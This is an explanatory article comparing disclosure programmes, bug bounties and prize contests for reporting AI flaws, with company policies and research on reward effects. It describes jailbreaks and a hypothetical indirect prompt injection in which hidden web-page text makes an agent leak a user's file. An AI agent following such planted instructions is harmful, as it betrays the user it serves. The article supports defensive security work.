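# Bug bounties, unpaid disclosure and prize contests for AI flaws

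## Three ways of inviting outsiders to report AI flaws

People outside an AI company often find flaws in its products, and companies have three main ways of inviting them to report those flaws. A vulnerability disclosure programme provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws but does not pay for reports. A bug bounty pays for each report the company accepts, and usually pays more for more serious flaws. A prize contest sets fixed tasks, scores the entrants' attempts and divides a fixed prize fund after a closing date.

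The three channels differ in what the organisation running them gets. With a disclosure programme, it permits testing, provides a place to send the results, and takes whatever arrives. With a bounty, it pays only for results, so it owes nothing to a researcher who searches for a month and finds no flaws. With a contest, it pays a fixed sum for effort on tasks it chooses, however many flaws the entrants find.

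A finding, meaning a reported flaw in an AI system, may be a security hole, such as a fault that lets a stranger read someone else's data. It may also be a safety failure, where the surrounding software works as designed and the model itself does something harmful. One common safety failure is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Indirect prompt injection is harder to place. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, in order to make the agent act against its own user. (An agent is a model that can take actions: open files, browse, send messages.)

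### From software bounties to AI

Some software companies have long paid outsiders to find faults. In 1983 Hunter & Ready advertised a Volkswagen Beetle as the reward for finding a bug in its operating system, and in 1995 Netscape offered bounties for bugs in a test version of its browser. Most companies offered nothing, and outsiders who found a flaw often had nowhere to report it. In 2011 two Dutch hackers, Jobert Abma and Michiel Prins, looked for security holes at 100 prominent technology companies and found some at every one. Many of the companies ignored their warnings, but Facebook did not. In 2012 the pair founded HackerOne with Merijn Terheggen and Alex Rice, Facebook's head of product security. Bugcrowd started in Sydney the same year.

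Both companies run platforms that host programmes for many organisations, which share a reporting system and a pool of registered researchers. In 2016 the US Department of Defense used HackerOne for a 24-day bounty called Hack the Pentagon. Researchers found 138 vulnerabilities and earned a little over $70,000, or roughly $500 per flaw. In 2025 HackerOne reported $81 million in bounties on its platform for the year. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes the rise of bounties as a truce between vendors and outside researchers, who began as antagonists, in which the researchers got money and the vendors got time to fix a flaw before the public heard of it.

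The idea of doing the same for AI predates today's chatbots. After a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed "AI-specific exploit bounties" among the questions for further research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared cash bounties with the older norm of responsible disclosure, which relies on goodwill and social incentives, and asked whether AI vendors would, or should, start to pay. They also asked whether a government, charity or philanthropist might fund bounties where no vendor could, for instance on open-source machine learning frameworks. On disclosure, they asked what "patching" a model could mean, and whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable, in which case private warnings would serve little purpose. Patching is a problem because retraining a model, unlike rewriting a faulty line of code, may make a bad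 behaviour rarer without removing it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". It argued that outsiders had too little incentive to report such problems and no formal process for doing so. Journalists, civil society groups and angry users on social media had done most of the exposing. If companies paid for reports, some of those people might go to the company first. As evidence, the report cited the many millions of dollars that software bounties had already paid out. Those payments show that people will report flaws for money, but they are weaker evidence that people can find the AI flaws that matter most. The report also cited Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' discovery of racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. That discovery took substantial analysis and resources, and it is not obvious that anyone would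 take on work of that size in the hope of a bounty.

The proposal's other reservations were that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance, and that a badly specified bounty could draw talented people into useless work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* partly answers the 2018 question about patching by suggesting that a company might pay for information about a flaw even when it has no fix, because users benefit from an accurate account of what a system gets wrong. In a software bounty, by contrast, the company usually pays for the chance to fix the flaw.

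Companies gradually began inviting outsiders to report AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, lists among the early efforts Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm, programmes at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic's 2024 bounty, which was open only to invited researchers.

### One finding, three routes

In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks a company's AI agent to summarise a web page. Text hidden on the page instructs the agent to send one of the user's files to an outside address, and the agent does it. This is an indirect prompt injection, and any security team would recognise the result as a leak of private data.

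**Unpaid disclosure.** The researcher first looks for a published policy. The clearest statement of what such a policy should contain is CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), in which the US cybersecurity agency orders federal civilian agencies to publish one. The directive does not bind AI companies, but it describes a full policy. The policy must state which systems and kinds of testing it covers and where to send a report. It must allow anonymous reports, and the agency may not restrict testing to vetted researchers or US citizens. It must also contain a safe harbour, a commitment not to pursue legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules. CISA says that without such a policy, people cannot find where to send a report, hear nothing back, or fear a lawsuit, and so they publish the flaw or keep quiet.

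A disclosure policy can be short. Gray Swan, a company that hosts AI contests, publishes one called *Security* for flaws in its own products. The company asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem and reasonable time before publication, and it promises not to sue.

After receiving a report, the company's staff triage it, which means checking whether it is valid, new and serious, and passing it to whoever can fix it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and, if the finder agrees, to credit them in anything the company publishes about the flaw. The agent case fits this policy badly, because the policy covers technical faults in Anthropic's websites and applications and excludes adversarial testing of models. Safety issues and jailbreaks go to a separate email address. The researcher may have to guess which route to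 use, since a leaked file looks like a technical fault but an agent that obeys a web page looks like a safety issue or jailbreak. If the same trick works on another company's agent, Anthropic asks for a separate report to each company.

Under the federal rule, an agency may ask finders only to wait a reasonable, limited time before publishing. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for written notice and sets no deadline for sending it.

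**A bug bounty.** When OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it listed a case close to the invented one, in which text from a third party reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information. The behaviour has to be reproducible at least half the time. If the agent gives up the file in only four trials out of ten, the report does not qualify, even though that rate might be enough for a real attacker. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage the reports and may move a safety report to the older security bounty.

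A valid report may still earn nothing, because companies normally don't pay for flaws that someone else has already reported. Under the rules of its public bounty as of May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can fully reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. If a second researcher makes the same agent leak a calendar through an email, and both leaks come from one fault, Anthropic pays one bounty. The finder again has to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else, though Anthropic leaves her free to report similar flaws to other companies. The safe harbour covers legal action, and Anthropic alone judges whether she acted in good faith. It does not rule out suspending her account, which may be the more likely penalty for someone who tests models every day.

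Some bounties are private, open only to invited or vetted researchers. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. Anthropic's 2024 bounty was for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of topics. According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, an entry counted as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) continues that search as a standing programme, separate from the company's software bounty.

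In a prize contest, the researcher can't use her discovery directly, because she made it on a real product and a contest accepts only attempts at its own tasks. She has to do something similar again in the organiser's scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one such contest, which ran on Gray Swan's Arena platform with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Brundage and Avin's group had wondered about public funding for this kind of work in 2018, and this contest received some. Entrants attacked 13 models through a web page that gave them immediate feedback and hid the models' names.

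In a prize contest, the organiser decides who may enter and what counts. Gray Swan requires entrants to be 18 or over, excludes people in five countries including Russia and Iran, bars automated tools, and treats its judges' decisions as final. Prizes go to the best entrants by rank or score. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) describes a $10,000 fund, with $4,000 for the top team, $3,000 for the second, $2,000 for the third, $1,000 for the fourth, and nothing for lower-ranked teams, however many levels they had solved.

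Gray Swan normally bars entrants from sharing their jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes. Organisers tend to publish a lot after a contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the attempts from Microsoft's contest as a public dataset, and the Gray Swan contest produced 271,588 chats and 8,648 successful attacks from 464 people. Material on that scale is useful for comparing models and training defences, but it doesn't help the user whose file went missing, and the researcher would still have to report the original leak through one of the other two channels.

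| | Disclosure programme | Bug bounty | Prize contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule | None; often public credit | A reward per accepted report, usually by severity; duplicates normally earn nothing | Shares of a fixed fund, by rank or score |
| Duration | Open-ended | Usually open-ended; private campaigns can be short | Fixed opening and closing dates |
| Eligibility | In principle anyone | Anyone the rules and sanctions law allow, or invited researchers only | Entrants who meet the age, country and conduct rules |
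| Sponsor's maximum cost | No rewards, but no ceiling on the work of checking | No natural ceiling on rewards or checking | The prize fund ($10,000 at Microsoft) plus the cost of running the event |
| Control over publication | The finder, after a waiting period; some companies ask for silence until they give notice | Mostly the company, through its terms | The organiser, at least until it has awarded the prizes |
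| Typical output | Unsolicited reports of whatever people noticed | Reproducible reports of flaws within scope | A large set of attempts at the same tasks |

To illustrate the row on cost, suppose that checking a report costs a company $100 and that 200 reports arrive. A disclosure programme then costs $20,000, even though it pays reporters nothing. A bounty programme that also pays $5,000 for each of ten accepted reports costs $70,000, and twice as many reports of the same quality would bring that to $140,000. A contest with a $50,000 prize fund pays out $50,000 in either case, though somebody still has to check the entries. These figures are invented, but they show why a finance department might like contests. CISA warns that rewards can bring in more reports and more poor ones, which raises the cost of checking as well as the amount paid in rewards.

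### Names that do not match

Official and commercial usage is looser than in the table. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, the White House budget office used "VDP" (vulnerability disclosure policy or programme) in a 2020 memorandum as an umbrella term covering bug bounties and even private penetration testing. In a directive issued the same day, CISA treated disclosure policies and bounties as separate.

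Companies also merge the channels. On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) stopped taking new reports at its unpaid programme on HackerOne and sent reporters to the paid bounty instead. Contests have started to look more like bounties. Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection now recurs, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The same report describes a three-week event with large prizes, which the AI developer Reflection is sponsoring together with other labs, and calls it a "public bug bounty". The event covers agents as companies deploy them, so it combines a contest's closing date with a bounty's real targets. For a researcher deciding whether to take part in such an event, the rules on payment and publication are a better guide than the label.

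## Which AI findings a company will pay for

A company that runs a bug bounty has to decide whether to pay for each report. The decision is easiest when a finding is discrete, reproducible, attributable and fixable. Companies seldom list these conditions together, but most of the reasons they give for refusing reports of AI flaws relate to one of them.

A finding is discrete if staff can count it. A repeat report normally earns nothing, so someone has to judge whether two reports describe the same flaw. With ordinary software, they can often tell by checking whether a single fix stops both attacks.

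A finding is reproducible if staff can make it happen again. If they can't, the company may have only a screenshot as evidence of the flaw, and it can't check later that a fix worked. Language models make this hard because their output is usually partly random. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which reviews the company's first year of paying for flaws in its generative AI products, describes well-written reports that staff could not reproduce even with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and an issue can vanish and return as training changes. When an attempt to reproduce a flaw fails, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they are running the test incorrectly, or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred attempts.

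The rarer a behaviour is, the more attempts it takes to check. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it occurs in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. If it occurs half the time, five attempts bring the chance of missing it down to about 3%.

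A finding is attributable when a fault in the company's own product harms someone other than the person who triggered it. If a user coaxes a chatbot into insulting him, the finding isn't attributable because nobody else is harmed. Attribution is harder when a company builds its product on another developer's model, because the fault may lie in a part the company doesn't control. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude payment for harm that people could already do with other tools, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer is already online.

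A fixable finding gives engineers something specific to change. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI's rules, which offer rewards for bug fixes but not for "general product improvements".

### Leaks, injections, jailbreaks and hallucinations

A leak of private data usually meets all four conditions. Staff can identify the data, repeat the steps that exposed it, name the person it belongs to and close the gap. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* mentions that OpenAI paid researchers at Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. Google pays for attacks that recover sensitive, non-public information from a model's training data, but not for those that recover public or harmless information. Staff also have to check that a leak is real, because the model may have made up the secret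 it appears to reveal.

Indirect prompt injection is a harder case, but companies can often find a way to pay for reports of it. The attacker and the victim are different people, which mostly settles attribution, and a successful attack has a definite result, such as a sent file or a changed setting. Counting separate flaws is more difficult because an attacker can reword the hidden instructions endlessly. A company can instead count the routes by which the text reached the agent, or the actions the agent should not have been able to take. Engineers can also make specific changes to those routes and actions. They may not know how to stop a model from ever following instructions in a web page, but they can require the user's approval before the agent sends a file.

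Google's rules follow this logic. When Google (2023) extended its bounty to generative AI that October, it accepted prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or assets. Two years later it opened a dedicated AI programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, this programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", yet its highest reward is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data. An injection that does so seems to be both excluded and worth up to $20,000. Google is probably paying for the consequence of an attack, whatever the technique. A researcher who has used an injection to make an agent delete someone's calendar would therefore do well to report the deletion as the flaw and explain the injection as the means.

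Jailbreaks meet fewer of the conditions, though reproducing one need not be a problem, since it may work every time. In its review, Google gave three other reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, which is a problem when the rule is to pay the first reporter. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case a complete fix may be impossible. If two people use different wording to get the same forbidden instructions out of a model, they may have found one weakness or two, and engineers can't settle which by inspecting a line of code.

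Google's point about the user's own session is the weakest of the three. It works for rude language, which only the person who asked for it sees, but not for instructions that would help the user hurt other people, because that harm happens outside the session.

Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are the AI findings least suited to a bounty. Almost any new question can produce one, the same question may get a correct answer on the next attempt, and the damage depends on somebody believing the answer. Correcting one falsehood also doesn't change the model's tendency to invent things.

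A company can accept much vaguer reports when no payment depends on them. If a user complains that a chatbot gave her bad advice about a medicine, nobody has to decide whether the complaint is new or whether she phrased her question badly. A developer can learn little from one such complaint, but several hundred may show a pattern worth training against. Google therefore directs reports of content problems to tools inside its products and asks for the model and context. In its 2023 bounty rules, OpenAI directed them to a feedback form. People who use these channels give up the chance of a reward and may never learn whether anyone acted on their reports.

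### What AI companies' policies accept

The best evidence on how widely companies draw these lines comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers merged the entries in nine AI product categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies, ranging from model developers to makers of coding assistants and data science software. For each company, they looked for a reporting policy on its website, on the bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts in a standard format.

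The researchers found 168 policies. Of the 264 companies, 36% had no reporting channel, about 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme and 40% had a bug bounty. The remaining 21 companies gave only an address or similar contact point. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers coded what those 48 had written and used archived copies to follow changes up to August 2025. Two of them first independently coded the same sample of 100 passages and agreed closely.

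The earliest AI clause found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes project management software, said in 2020 that it would consider prompt injections. Few other companies added AI clauses until 2023, and most of the changes came in 2024 and 2025.

The table shows how many times policies in the study put some kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

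| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage from a model | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
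| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies were most willing to accept a flaw when the policy described it by the security rule it broke, such as access to another customer's data, and less willing when the policy named a technique or a kind of bad answer. The numbers are small enough that one more company accepting jailbreaks would raise that share from 27% to 33%. The share for harmful output is especially hard to interpret because the category is so broad. The study's text gives it as both 42% and 45%, and the counts support 45%.

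Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies excluded AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected of the model. Five said they could not reproduce such flaws reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they could not patch them, although much of the debate concerns how hard models are to repair. A researcher can respond to the first objection by returning with evidence that the flaw harms someone. Some policies allow for this. Priceline, the travel company, reviews AI reports case by case and pays when someone can exploit the flaw "in a meaningful way".

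A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI flaws. The study classed 115 companies as silent, meaning they accepted reports but had not adapted their policies to AI. One was Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its policy didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had patched one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Only seven companies refused AI reports outright. Another eight, including OpenAI at the time, kept AI issues out of their main programmes but accepted them through an unpaid form or email address.

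Only 33 companies published reward information that applied to AI flaws, fewer than offered bounties. Twenty of them used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None set its top AI reward above its top reward for a conventional flaw, so the published maximums alone give a researcher who can find both kinds no reason to specialise in AI.

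The policies differed most in legal protection. Of those that mentioned AI, 67% contained a safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't mention it. Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause a company to offer a safe harbour, since companies with fuller policies tended to include more of everything, such as response times and lists of what was in scope. Either way, researchers who can't tell from a policy whether AI flaws count usually have no promise against legal action either. Proposals for a common safe harbour are meant to provide that protection.

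A company may reject reports that its policy seems to invite, or quietly pay for reports that the policy seems to exclude. The study had no access to private programmes, and it covers only the period up to August 2025, before Google launched its dedicated AI programme and OpenAI changed its rules.

### OpenAI's rules in 2023 and 2026

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported that OpenAI opened its first bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and excluded model safety. In the programme rules, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that addressing them often takes substantial research. It would not pay for getting a model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code, unless the output had a further, verifiable effect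 on the security of one of its services. It also reserved the right to reward academic research on model safety in what it called very limited cases.

OpenAI refused to pay for reports of model issues, but it extended its safe harbour to research on them, provided that people followed the policy. Someone who jailbroke ChatGPT and sent the result to the feedback form could expect that protection.

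OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced on 25 March 2026, accepts reports of problems that carry a real risk of abuse or harm, even when they are not security vulnerabilities. Most of the user harms it covers involve agents. Researchers can report agents that are hijacked by someone else's text, or that take other harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI also pays for ways to make its agents do forbidden things at scale on its own website, for model outputs that expose proprietary information about reasoning, and for ways around its account bans and its controls on automated use. Much of this coverage protects OpenAI at least as much as its users.

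OpenAI's bug bounty for abuse and safety risks pays up to $7,500, at the company's discretion, for a severe and consistently reproducible issue reported with clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. At the time, the maximum for security flaws was $100,000, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. OpenAI has since raised that maximum to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

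OpenAI's new programme keeps most of the reasoning behind its 2023 position. Jailbreaks are still outside the public programme. OpenAI may pay for flaws that fit none of the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to what it said model safety issues lacked in 2023. The products have changed more than the conditions for payment. Engineers have no obvious way to stop a chatbot from writing something offensive, but if an agent emails someone's tax return to a stranger, staff can observe, repeat and block that action.

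The 50% threshold for hijacking an agent is the strictest of the new conditions. It suits the people who check reports because, as the arithmetic above shows, a handful of attempts will nearly always confirm a flaw that works that often. But a flaw that falls far short of the threshold can still affect many users. If hidden text on a popular web page hijacks only one agent in fifty, and 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker can expect to reach about 200 users.

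### Whether the rules are too narrow

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the 50% rule on these grounds, calling it "far too high of a burden". It suggests that a much lower rate, perhaps even a single success, should be enough, because a group trying to build a weapon needs a model's help only once. The essay also quotes a more lenient passage from OpenAI's detailed programme rules, under which the company accepts partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is serious enough and the researcher can show that it was not a fluke. A one-in-fifty hijacking might therefore earn a reward. Because the announcement and the rules differ, a researcher has to do the work before finding out which one OpenAI will apply.

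If a company accepted a single success as enough, someone could run the same attack thousands of times and report the few strange results that came up by chance. The company would then have to run many more attempts to find out which of them meant anything. As a compromise, it could ask for the success rate and the number of attempts, and reduce the reward as the rate falls. Google already adjusts its abuse rewards for an attack's probability as well as its impact, from a maximum of $13,337 down to public credit and no money. However, it judges probability by the conditions an attacker has to meet and the chance that the victim notices, not by how often a model misbehaves.

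The essay's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. When its author looked at the programme's page, OpenAI had rewarded six safety reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Quinn had found two rewards averaging $500 in the first few days. The security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but it had been open for almost three years, so the totals are not a fair comparison. The author thinks safety rewards are most likely rare because OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. But too few people may have heard of the programme, or OpenAI may be reading its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish the reports it accepts and rejects, or its reasons. The author proposes that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected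 reports, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

There is also some evidence that bounties miss the harms people most often complain about. Piao and colleagues matched 47 of their companies to about 320 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the cases, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The true gap may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on press coverage, and a chatbot's embarrassing answer is more likely to be covered than a security hole that a company fixed quietly. The researchers recommended that companies at least track such problems through dedicated channels and share the data with outside researchers, but did not conclude that companies should pay for the reports.

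The companies reply that some risks cannot be patched. Google's rules describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". Their example is an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. Spammers could use the same feature to build a database of targets. Removing it would take it away from everyone else, so the sensible response is to limit how many contacts a person can look up. Google would pay for a report that no such limit existed. It would have less use for a hundred reports that contact lookup can be misused, and it sees jailbreaks in much the same way. Paying for every jailbreak could cost an unlimited amount and leave the model about as easy to jailbreak as before.

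That is a good argument against paying for jailbreaks one at a time. It does not justify secrecy, since a company can explain why it rejected a report even if it could not have fixed the flaw. Companies can also pay in other ways. In 2024 Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which would pay for their effort without pricing each result. Another option is to define a jailbreak tightly enough to meet the conditions. Anthropic did so by requiring answers to a set list of questions, and OpenAI does much the same in a private biology programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak.

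Some buyers can use a report even if the flaw is never fixed. 0DIN, a bounty programme backed by Firefox maker Mozilla, turns reports into tests and threat information for corporate customers. It offers $500 for a jailbreak, which gets round a model's refusal, and up to $15,000 for the most severe flaws, according to CyberSecTools' product directory entry *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*. A jailbreak that no developer can patch may still be worth $500 to 0DIN, because its customers want to know whether their own systems are exposed to it. The entry does not show how many reports 0DIN has bought at these prices.

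## How the size of a reward changes what researchers find

Companies raise rewards in the hope of getting reports they would not otherwise receive, but some reports arrive without any payment. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) describes how hackers who found flaws in popular software in the 1990s grew frustrated because companies ignored them or reported them to the authorities. Some began publishing their findings without pay on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. They wanted outsiders like themselves to be taken seriously, and they wanted to swap ideas with people inside the industry.

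### Why people report without pay

Credit has the clearest practical value. Wachs notes that a public record of hacking well-known companies can substitute for a degree in applications for security jobs, and may matter most to people in developing countries. If the person who reported a flaw asks for credit, OpenAI will include their name or alias in any advisory it publishes about the flaw. On HackerOne, researchers also collect reputation points. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, point out that researchers need a good reputation there to get invitations to private programmes, so some unpaid work helps them get paid work later.

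Other people have already found a flaw and want permission to report it more than they want money. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers. Nearly 25% had held back a flaw for fear of liability because the affected company had no disclosure policy. A safe harbour might have been enough to get them to report it.

Someone who stumbles on a data leak while using a product has spent no time looking for it and only has to write it up. Concern for the people whose data is leaking may be reason enough to do so. That motive is hard to measure, because someone who wants credit for the discovery may send the same email.

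Survey results differ on how much money matters to bounty hunters. In a 2019 HackerOne survey that Wachs cites, around 40% of respondents took part in bounties to learn and build a career, 14% hacked for the money and 13% for fun. The sample was not representative. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, found that bounty hunters ranked money as the top benefit and put reputation and non-monetary rewards last, although other motives mattered more than money to eight of the interviewees. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their results may not conflict.

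What people do would be better evidence than what they say, but there seems to be no clean comparison of paid and unpaid programmes. The closest is a 2015 study by Zhao and colleagues of HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform where most programmes paid nothing. According to Walshe and Simpson's summary, Wooyun gained almost 200 new researchers a month and HackerOne about 75. But the study also found that programmes offering money attracted more researchers than those offering only thanks or a place in a hall of fame.

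The platform totals say little about pay, because the platforms differed in so much else. Wooyun was the main platform in China, and it published flaws after a delay, which put pressure on companies to fix them. That may have attracted researchers who were tired of being ignored. (Wooyun shut down in 2016, after the authorities arrested several of its members.)

The evidence on quality is even thinner. Walshe and Simpson looked at 3,000 recent public reports on HackerOne and found that 9.6% had earned nothing, which they link to researchers' willingness to work without the promise of money. But these were the reports with a severity rating of "none", and some of the people who sent them may have hoped to be paid.

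### Elasticity, and why comparing programmes misleads

A company that already pays needs to know how many more flaws it would hear about if it paid more. Economists express this as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in findings ÷ percentage change in reward

Doubling the reward doubles the number of findings if the elasticity is 1, but increases it by about 20% if the elasticity is 0.2.

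Sridhar and Ng made what they describe as the first academic estimate of how the number of valid reports changes with the size of a bug bounty. They used HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, which gave them more than 3,800 monthly counts of valid reports to individual programmes. The median elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a 10% larger bounty is associated with about 1% to 2% more reports. They concluded that researchers are largely motivated by things other than money, so companies with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty. Walshe and Simpson found a similarly weak link, with differences in average bounty accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports that HackerOne programmes received.

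The link between reward size and the number of reports may also look weak because programmes change as they age. Researchers find the easy flaws first, and HackerOne has observed that bounty payments rise as a programme gets older. An old programme may therefore pay well but receive few reports, because the remaining flaws are hard to find. Comparing programmes without accounting for age would then make money look ineffective even if researchers cared about it a great deal.

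Sridhar and Ng tried to get round this problem with statistical techniques. One technique uses large public data breaches, which might push companies to start bounties for reasons unrelated to how many reports existing programmes receive. But they had no measure of how much software each programme covered or how severe the reports were, so their estimate gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that exposes every customer's password.

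### Google's increase in July 2024

Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards there had been largely unchanged since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal data to study what happened next. All six authors had posts at Google, which explains their access to the data and is also a reason to look closely at the weaker results.

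Google sorts its products into tiers by how much damage a flaw could do, and it raised rewards more in some tiers than in others. Tier 0 covers products with global impact. For a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers, the reward more than tripled in Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $75,000 for ordinary Google applications, and stayed between $1,337 and $5,000 for the lowest-priority products.

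The data covers 957 bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024. Wang and colleagues counted only distinct bugs that Google's reviewers classed as vulnerabilities, and excluded those from research grants or special events. For comparison, they used two Google programmes whose rewards did not change, one for abuse risks and one for open-source software, with 367 bugs from 199 researchers. They stopped at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for finding bugs became popular.

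The simplest test compares monthly averages. The main programme received 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of about 37%. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.007). Bugs received by the comparison programmes rose by 11%, which could easily be chance. But this test can't separate the effect of the reward from anything else that changed over those two years, including an upward trend that had already begun.

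Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity test, which looks for a sudden jump at the moment of the change. It fits one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to those after it:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of bugs in a month, and T is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. D is 0 before the reward increase and 1 from July onwards, and ε is random variation. β₁ is the size of the jump, and β₂ shows whether the trend became steeper. The method assumes that without the reward increase, the bug count would have continued smoothly through July.

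For all bugs together, the estimated jump was about 10 a month. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so the test can't establish that the higher rewards increased the total.

The results were stronger for some kinds of bug. In the table, severity means how serious the attack is, regardless of where the bug was found. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit".

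| Kind of bug | Rise in monthly average | p-value | Estimated jump in July 2024 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.94 | 0.007 | 10.08 | 0.27 |
| Tier 0 | 3.00 | below 0.001 | 2.34 | 0.028 |
| High or critical severity | 5.45 | 0.023 | 6.33 | 0.418 |
| High merit | 3.17 | below 0.001 | 3.95 | 0.067 |

Only the Tier 0 result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level on both tests. Tier 0 bugs rose from about 1% of the total to about 7%, or from roughly one every three months before the reward increase to roughly three a month after it.

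The discontinuity test may miss a real effect that builds up slowly. A hard bug can take months to find, and some researchers may not have heard about the new rewards right away. A gradual effect should appear as a steeper trend after July, but none of the estimated changes in trend was statistically significant either, which isn't surprising with only six months of data after the increase.

Another check weakens the 37% figure. In October 2024 Google moved its Cloud products into a separate programme with similarly high rewards, and the publicity may have brought in more reports. Wang and colleagues had counted the two programmes together. When they removed all Cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the main programme's total before the split, the overall increase disappeared. Part of the reason may be a large grant in December 2024 that drew top researchers away from ordinary bug hunting.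 Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still increased. The higher rewards therefore very probably brought Google better bugs, though it is doubtful that they brought many more.

Researchers seem to have shifted some of their effort away from medium-value targets. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by 15 percentage points, or about half. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible improvement, since medium-value bugs also take up triage time.

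### Working out the elasticities

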